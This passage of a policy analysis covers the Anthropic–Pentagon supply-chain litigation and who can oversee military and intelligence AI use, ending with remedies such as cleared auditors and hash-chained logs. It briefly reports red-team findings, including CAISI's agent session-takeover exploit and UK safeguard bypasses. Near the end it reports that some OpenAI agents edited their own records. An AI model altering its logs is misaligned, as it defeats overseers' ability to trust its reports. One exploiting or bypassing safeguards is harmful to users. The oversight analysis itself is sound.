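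The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. She also left the department free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

Her ruling is strongest on the conceded ban and the missing steps. Her finding about motive is more debatable, because the officials complained about Anthropic's refusal and its publicity in the same posts, and it is hard to know what they would have done if the company had refused quietly.

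### The appeals court's ruling

Hegseth's second finding rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that act can ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the decision, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). This case therefore never came before Lin. The Council on Foreign Relations found only one earlier public use of the act, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. That order covered only contracts with intelligence agencies.

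In April the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war.

The judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

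The two statutes are worded similarly, but Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" may do, while Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to Steptoe, the majority held that Section 4713 requires no bad motive, so Claude could be a supply-chain risk even if Anthropic meant no harm. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security.

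The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The record on such incidents in Lin's case was more favourable to the company. It contained no sign of malice behind the refusals and no objection from Amodei to the operation that an executive had questioned. The two courts also addressed different questions. A refusal without malice is weak evidence of sabotage but some evidence that a model might be unreliable.

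The courts disagreed more directly on the constitutional questions. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against the company, but found no link between the two. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. The court also found the procedure fair because the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to contest them.

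The majority's explanation fits the exclusion from defence contracts fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, or why Trump extended the ban to agencies with no role in defence. Lin reviewed both of these actions, among others, and they are much stronger evidence of punishment than the department's decision about its own systems.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read section 4713 as requiring the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, and would have held that Hegseth used it unlawfully. At the hearing in May, according to Axios, she had said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness." Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that she called the government's action "a spectacular overreach".

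Each side has some support in the text. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read the last, general word in such a list as covering only things similar to the others. That would favour Henderson. But Congress wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach further.

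Henderson's reading seems better suited to frontier models because the majority's would cover almost any supplier. Every developer uses training to shape what its model will and won't do, and every model FitzGerald and colleagues tested refused some military requests. If shaping a model without malice can count as manipulation, then the main protection for OpenAI, Google and xAI is that a secretary's decision must be reasonable. A company that knows this may agree to terms it considers unsafe. It may also keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, depriving the department of information it needs.

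### After the rulings

The rulings left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but still able to work with civilian agencies. They don't strictly contradict each other on the statutes. According to Steptoe, the appeals court didn't dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 or her view that Anthropic had shown no bad motive. The department needed only one valid exclusion to keep Claude out.

Even so, the reach of that exclusion was unclear. By 19 October the department had not posted a formal order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. It had also suggested that contractors may not use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, which could matter more than either judgment to the company with the radar and the payroll. Steptoe thinks such a restriction may exceed the department's authority.

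On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare, so a rehearing is less certain than that pattern suggests. But the other judges have a good reason to take the case, because the panel split over the meaning of a law that judges have seldom interpreted and that affects every company selling AI to the government. The court had not announced a decision when Morse published his article on 20 November.

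## Who checks, and what secrecy lets them see

Someone would have to read the logs of a government network to learn whether an official had used a model to search the tax records of people organising a march. Most of the people who can read them work for the executive branch, as the official does. Judges, legislators, reporters and the organisers are more independent, but few of them will see the logs, and the organisers may not know there is anything to look for.

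Secrecy often has a good reason. If the Department of Defense published how often its model misses a launcher under a particular kind of netting, opposing armies would buy that netting. But the same rules cover mistakes and abuses, and someone who is refused a document can't tell what it contains. The Pentagon's investigation of the strike at Minab, for example, is still unpublished.

Several bodies check parts of this work. Those closest to the analyst tend to see the most and have the least freedom to object.

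### The supplier

A system on an isolated network can record every request, every document the model opened, every answer and everything a filter blocked. Whoever runs the network keeps those records, and Anthropic had no access to them. OpenAI's cleared staff may see more, because OpenAI says its models run from the cloud.

A security clearance lets an engineer see how an agency uses a model but limits whom he or she can tell. An engineer who noticed thousands of marchers' names in the agency's requests could report this to an inspector general or to an intelligence committee in Congress. Telling a newspaper could be a crime, and so could telling the company's own directors if they had no clearance. If the contract allows any lawful use, the company may have no grounds to object anyway.

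A supplier's business records can also reveal something about how a customer uses its services. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In August *The Guardian* and two partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then checked its business records without opening the customer's files, found support for parts of the story, and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. It found this evidence only after journalists had told it where to look, and only because the data was on its cloud.

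### Inside the department

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes much of the department's guidance on testing AI and is also responsible for spreading AI through the department. Since August 2025 it has reported to Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic. The office has good access but little incentive to report bad news. Its generative AI task force did, however, criticise the available testing methods.

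The department has begun to require records of some AI use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require AI services for writing software to let designated officials audit and monitor them, and require teams to record which models and versions they used. Code from a model also counts as unverified until someone has reviewed it. The rules don't cover models that summarise intelligence or propose targets, where the same records would be at least as useful.

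The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has more independence. Congress created the office in 1983 because the services had been evaluating their own weapons. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, has a legal right to the department's test data, and must report on a major weapon before it can go into full production. The office's findings can be blunt, and it once called the accuracy of the gun on the Air Force's F-35 fighter unacceptable.

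In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said the office was doing work that the law didn't require and that others duplicated. It oversees more than 200 programmes, or at least four for each remaining person. The budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported would reduce its resources further, while the Senate committee's bill would give it more to test. The power to demand test data is much less useful if the office has too few people to review the data. Frontier models add to the workload because each new version needs fresh tests.

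Military lawyers advise commanders on targets and review new weapons. They can see nearly everything about a strike, and they have resisted political pressure before. In early 2003 senior lawyers from all four services objected in writing to the legal reasoning behind harsh interrogation methods. The Defense Department completed its report on the methods without adopting their view, and the public didn't see the memos until 2005. Lawyers can advise against an order, but a commander or secretary decides. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks. Their successors have the same formal powers, but the dismissals give them a strong reason to use those powers cautiously.

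Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside their own agencies. They can demand documents, and their staff hold clearances. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but must then tell Congress why. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

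The office can still find fault with its own secretary. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone. He declined an interview. Investigators had the authority to see the messages, but the app had deleted many of them, so they relied partly on the copy that *The Atlantic* had published.

### Government evaluators

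Two government bodies test frontier models before or soon after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits CAISI with success "even on a low budget" and wants the government to fund and staff it properly.

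Both have found faults that developers had missed. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with a known method of manipulating agents, could let an attacker take control of a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The British institute has reported finding a general way around the safeguards in every system it has tested.

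Access to classified information can help testers in this kind of work. CSET describes evaluations in which CAISI and the national laboratories use classified data to judge what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons does similar work on Anthropic's models. A company couldn't run these tests alone because it lacks the classified data needed to judge the model's answers. But the evaluators usually see only the model, not the system that a military contractor builds around it. They could certify that a model is hard to trick into designing a pathogen without learning whether it leaves families out of summaries.

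President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the intelligence agencies a larger role in such testing. Under the order, officials design a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

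The White House finalised the details by early August but has not published them. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results or admit that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

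The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch an error. An error could delay a harmless model for a month or let a dangerous one pass. Another problem, which the order doesn't address, is that the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign networks, so it may want for itself the abilities it is assessing.

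It is unclear how voluntary the process is. De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days while officials were drafting the framework. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a review.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who could question OpenAI's or Google's staff would be a real addition to oversight, but the accord concerns how companies run themselves, and the government owns the logs of a classified network.

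### Congress, the surveillance court and the privacy board

Congress has the widest powers of any outside body. It can change the law, cut a budget, subpoena documents and question a secretary under oath. The law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". But few members and fewer staff can see the most secret programmes, and they often have to know what to ask for. Congress's own auditors, at the Government Accountability Office, reported in December 2023 that the Defense Department could not say how large its AI workforce was because it hadn't defined who counted as part of it.

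The Senate intelligence committee's investigation of CIA interrogations after 2001 is the best example of what Congress can discover. Its staff went through more than six million pages and concluded that the methods were harsher and less useful than the agency had told Congress. The CIA's inspector general confirmed that agency employees improperly searched a computer network the committee's staff were using during the investigation. The work took over three years, and few committees would put that much effort into examining a model's prompts.

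Oversight also depends heavily on who has the majority, since the majority's chairs usually control subpoenas. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, take over in January, and have promised investigations that cover AI companies and surveillance, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new group of House members from both parties also plans to look into why AI systems malfunction or are compromised, drawing on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Such groups have no subpoena power, so this one will depend on what those contacts are willing to share.

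The surveillance court has eleven federal judges, who also hear ordinary cases. It can refuse to approve a surveillance programme or demand changes. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government on important questions, but in most cases it hears only from the government. In 2011 the government told the court how one kind of NSA collection worked, which allowed the court to find that the collection was sweeping up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and to rule that the agency's rules for handling them broke the law.

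The court may not notice when officials leave something out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four applications without seeing the FBI's files, which the inspector general could check them against. A court that relies on an agency's description of an AI tool has the same weakness, though the court's reported objection in March 2026 to tools for processing raw data suggests that it sometimes asks the right questions.

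The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has access to classified information and some independence. Its five members come from both parties, its staff hold clearances, and it can publish its findings. In 2014 it reported that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made no concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme the next year. But the board's authority is limited to efforts against terrorism, so it might not cover a model that profiles protesters for some other purpose. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum.

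### The 2024 framework and its replacement

For a time, US agencies had a single set of written rules for AI in national security. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued under President Biden in October 2024, sorted uses by risk.

It barred agencies from using AI to track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people in charge of the estimate. Agencies could not issue intelligence written entirely by AI without warning readers. They also had to keep a person involved in actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording is wider than the ban in the Senate committee's bill, and might have covered a model that briefed the president on his options.

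The word "solely" weakened the ban on tracking, because an official who wanted a list of 40,000 marchers could claim to be interested in traffic or public order as well. The rule on casualty estimates was more useful. It mentioned "identifying the presence of noncombatants", so it applied directly to the summariser at the depot, and someone could have checked whether the testing had taken place.

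A second group of uses, called "high-impact", was allowed with safeguards. It included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from their faces. Autonomous weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write down what the AI was for and why it would do the job better than the alternatives, then test it in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone who hadn't helped to develop the system had to evaluate it. The agency also had to train users, take steps against automation bias and protect staff who reported problems. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

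An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices for up to a year at a time after finding in writing that following them would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The waivers did not extend to the banned uses. The officer could not delegate the power to grant them and had to report each one to the White House within three days. Agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year. Breaking Defense expected a framework with such waivers to regulate sensitive uses without hindering competition with China.

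The framework no longer binds anyone. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the memorandum behind the framework "and associated guidance". Agencies had been required to follow the framework's minimum practices since April 2025, a little over 13 months.

NSPM-11 sets broad aims instead of a list. Agencies must not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders remain accountable for respecting the law. The memorandum also orders common methods for testing AI in national security systems and an annual review of the directive on autonomous weapons. Its most specific rules concern suppliers. Companies must not be able to disable or materially change a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves, and agencies should end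 contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. If an agency head makes an exception, the White House must receive a written report within 30 days.

The memorandum required officials to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, but none appears to have been published. The policy was supposed to match the Office of Management and Budget's civilian rules where appropriate. Those rules also require safeguards for high-impact uses, so the policy could restore a good part of the old framework. A classified annex was due the same day, and outsiders can't tell what it permits.

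Readers of NSPM-11 disagree about its direction. The privacy group EPIC titled its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and the order signed three days earlier. Klare has a point about the companies, which now face more government attention. But EPIC is closer to the truth about the agencies' own conduct, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to the law, while the old framework forbade certain uses in words an inspector could apply. Like NSPM-11, though, the framework had the weakness of giving nobody outside the government a right to sue.

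Agencies are also writing their own rules. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026, and the new version covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. It keeps a ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, but the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including the bans. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or end date. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* adds that the officer must document the reasons and can't waive the law or governmentwide policy. These limits matter, but much of their force depends on the governmentwide policy that NSPM-11 promised.

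The waiver could soon matter for a $125 million contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the same department, awarded in September. According to FedScoop, the contracted services could monitor a million people and look for signs of crime before it happens. The agency said it would check any AI in the contract against the directive.

### Allied rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own AI rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. They require each part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and they require teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The public can read the rules, which is an advantage over a classified annex, but the ministry judges whether its own staff have followed them.

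NATO has six principles for AI, including lawfulness, traceability and "governability", which includes being able to switch a system off. A review board of representatives from member countries is working to turn them into standards. The principles do not give one ally the right to inspect another's systems, even where both use Maven.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law with large fines, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the Act would apply if a defence ministry lent its model to ordinary police to identify marchers, but not if an intelligence service did the same work for national security. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that countries outside Europe can join, does not cover national defence. It also lets governments exclude national security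 activities, on the understanding that these still respect human rights law.

Other European law still applies despite these exemptions, so the gap they leave is smaller than it seems. A person in France or Britain can take a complaint about surveillance to the European Court of Human Rights, whatever tool the agency used, while Americans have no equivalent court above their national courts.

Britain also has an overseer with both access and independence. Under a 2016 law, senior judges must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors can examine an agency's systems and records. In 2019 the commissioner concluded that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had been holding intercepted data unlawfully, without the safeguards its warrants depended on, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled against MI5. MI5 had known about the risk for years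 before it told the commissioner, so even this system relied partly on the agency to report itself. But once the inspectors knew, they could examine MI5's systems themselves, and a lawsuit made much of the story public.

### Which claims an outsider can check

The table takes one claim for each of the three goals and sets out the evidence a sceptic would want.

| Goal | Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence | Which outsider can see it |
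|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Analysts find more launchers with the model than without it | An operational test with two equal groups of teams | The department's testers | Congressional committees and their auditors; the public may get a short summary |
| Safe | The summariser leaves civilians out of fewer than one brief in 1,000 | Months of comparison with the original reports, and a record of every known omission | The department and its contractor | Nobody routinely; committees if they ask |
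| Consistent with democratic values | No agency has used the model to profile lawful protesters | Complete query logs, the stated reasons and the legal advice | The agency and its lawyers | The surveillance court for Section 702 data; intelligence committees if they ask; for bought data, no court |

The claim about effectiveness is the easiest for outsiders to check because testing law already requires reports to Congress on major weapons, though a language model that a contractor adds to an existing system might not count as a major weapon. The third claim is the hardest to check because it is a claim that something never happened. One accurate log entry can disprove it, but proving it requires confidence that the log is complete.

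### Remedies

Outside auditors with security clearances could see what the public can't. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models under the June order. A developer would give the centre access to its model, and the centre would run the classified tests on an isolated system and keep the full logs. It would then report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it fell short, or that the tests were inconclusive. The NSA's director would still decide. The federation roughly estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

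The money is small compared with the department's spending on models. Four contracts in 2025 alone had a combined ceiling of $800 million. Independence is harder to secure. The centres are good judges of AI companies' claims because they don't depend on those companies, but they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them. If they audited how the department uses models, they would be judging the organisation that pays them. It would help if Congress received their reports at the same time as the department, and if the Government Accountability Office chose what they examine.

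Declassified summaries reach more people, but their writers choose what to leave out, and the executive branch controls what may be published. The Senate committee voted to release a summary of its interrogation report in April 2014, then spent eight months arguing with the administration over what to black out. The full report, more than 6,700 pages, is still secret. The amount of classified material is another obstacle. An Air Force notice described frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. At a minute a page, reading them would take one person about 1,200 working years. The department plans to use AI tools to help with classification. These might speed up releases, but tools that learn from past decisions could also learn to overclassify.

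Numbers are easier to release than documents. De Mooy notes that US export controls have long used public thresholds for things like computing speed while keeping the methods of assessment secret. The department could announce that it will use a summariser only if tests show that the summariser omits civilians from fewer than one brief in 1,000. Voters and legislators could then argue about whether that limit is strict enough, and an enemy would gain little from knowing it. The public would still need someone with a clearance to confirm that the summariser had met the standard, so published thresholds work best together with auditors.

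Incident reports could reveal faults that no test had anticipated. The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for them, and Lau and colleagues list proposals in Congress for reporting by AI companies. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the term again in its published text. CSET suggests that a government body receive sensitive reports and pass them to agencies that can act on them. It also suggests giving employees of AI companies a secure way to report, and warns that too much secrecy would keep others from responding to real harm.

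The number of reports says little by itself, since a base that reports 40 incidents may simply be more honest than one that reports four. Auditors can estimate how many go unreported by searching independently. Suppose staff report 40 omissions of civilians in a year, and auditors who haven't seen those reports find 20, of which 10 are also on the staff's list. The auditors' sample suggests that staff catch about half, so the true total is probably near 80:

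40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

This method, which biologists also use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, assumes that the two searches are independent. If staff and auditors both tend to miss subtle omissions, the real figure is higher than 80.

All of these remedies need records that nobody has secretly changed. To make changes detectable, software computes a short code, called a hash, from each log entry. Changing even one letter of the entry produces a completely different hash. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would break the match with every later one. Someone who controlled the whole log could still recompute all the hashes, so the agency would send the latest hash every day to an outsider, such as the surveillance court. The hash can't be used to work out the log's contents, so no secret leaves the network, but the court could later use it to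 check whether the log it was shown had been changed.

This would have exposed the kind of edits that some of OpenAI's agents made to their own records in July, if the log had captured the original entries first. It would also help an inspector general who arrives after the messages have disappeared. It would not catch a search that the system never logged, or an official who typed a false reason for one. Someone also has to be free to demand the log when the hashes don't match, and in 2025 the president dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and most of the privacy board.
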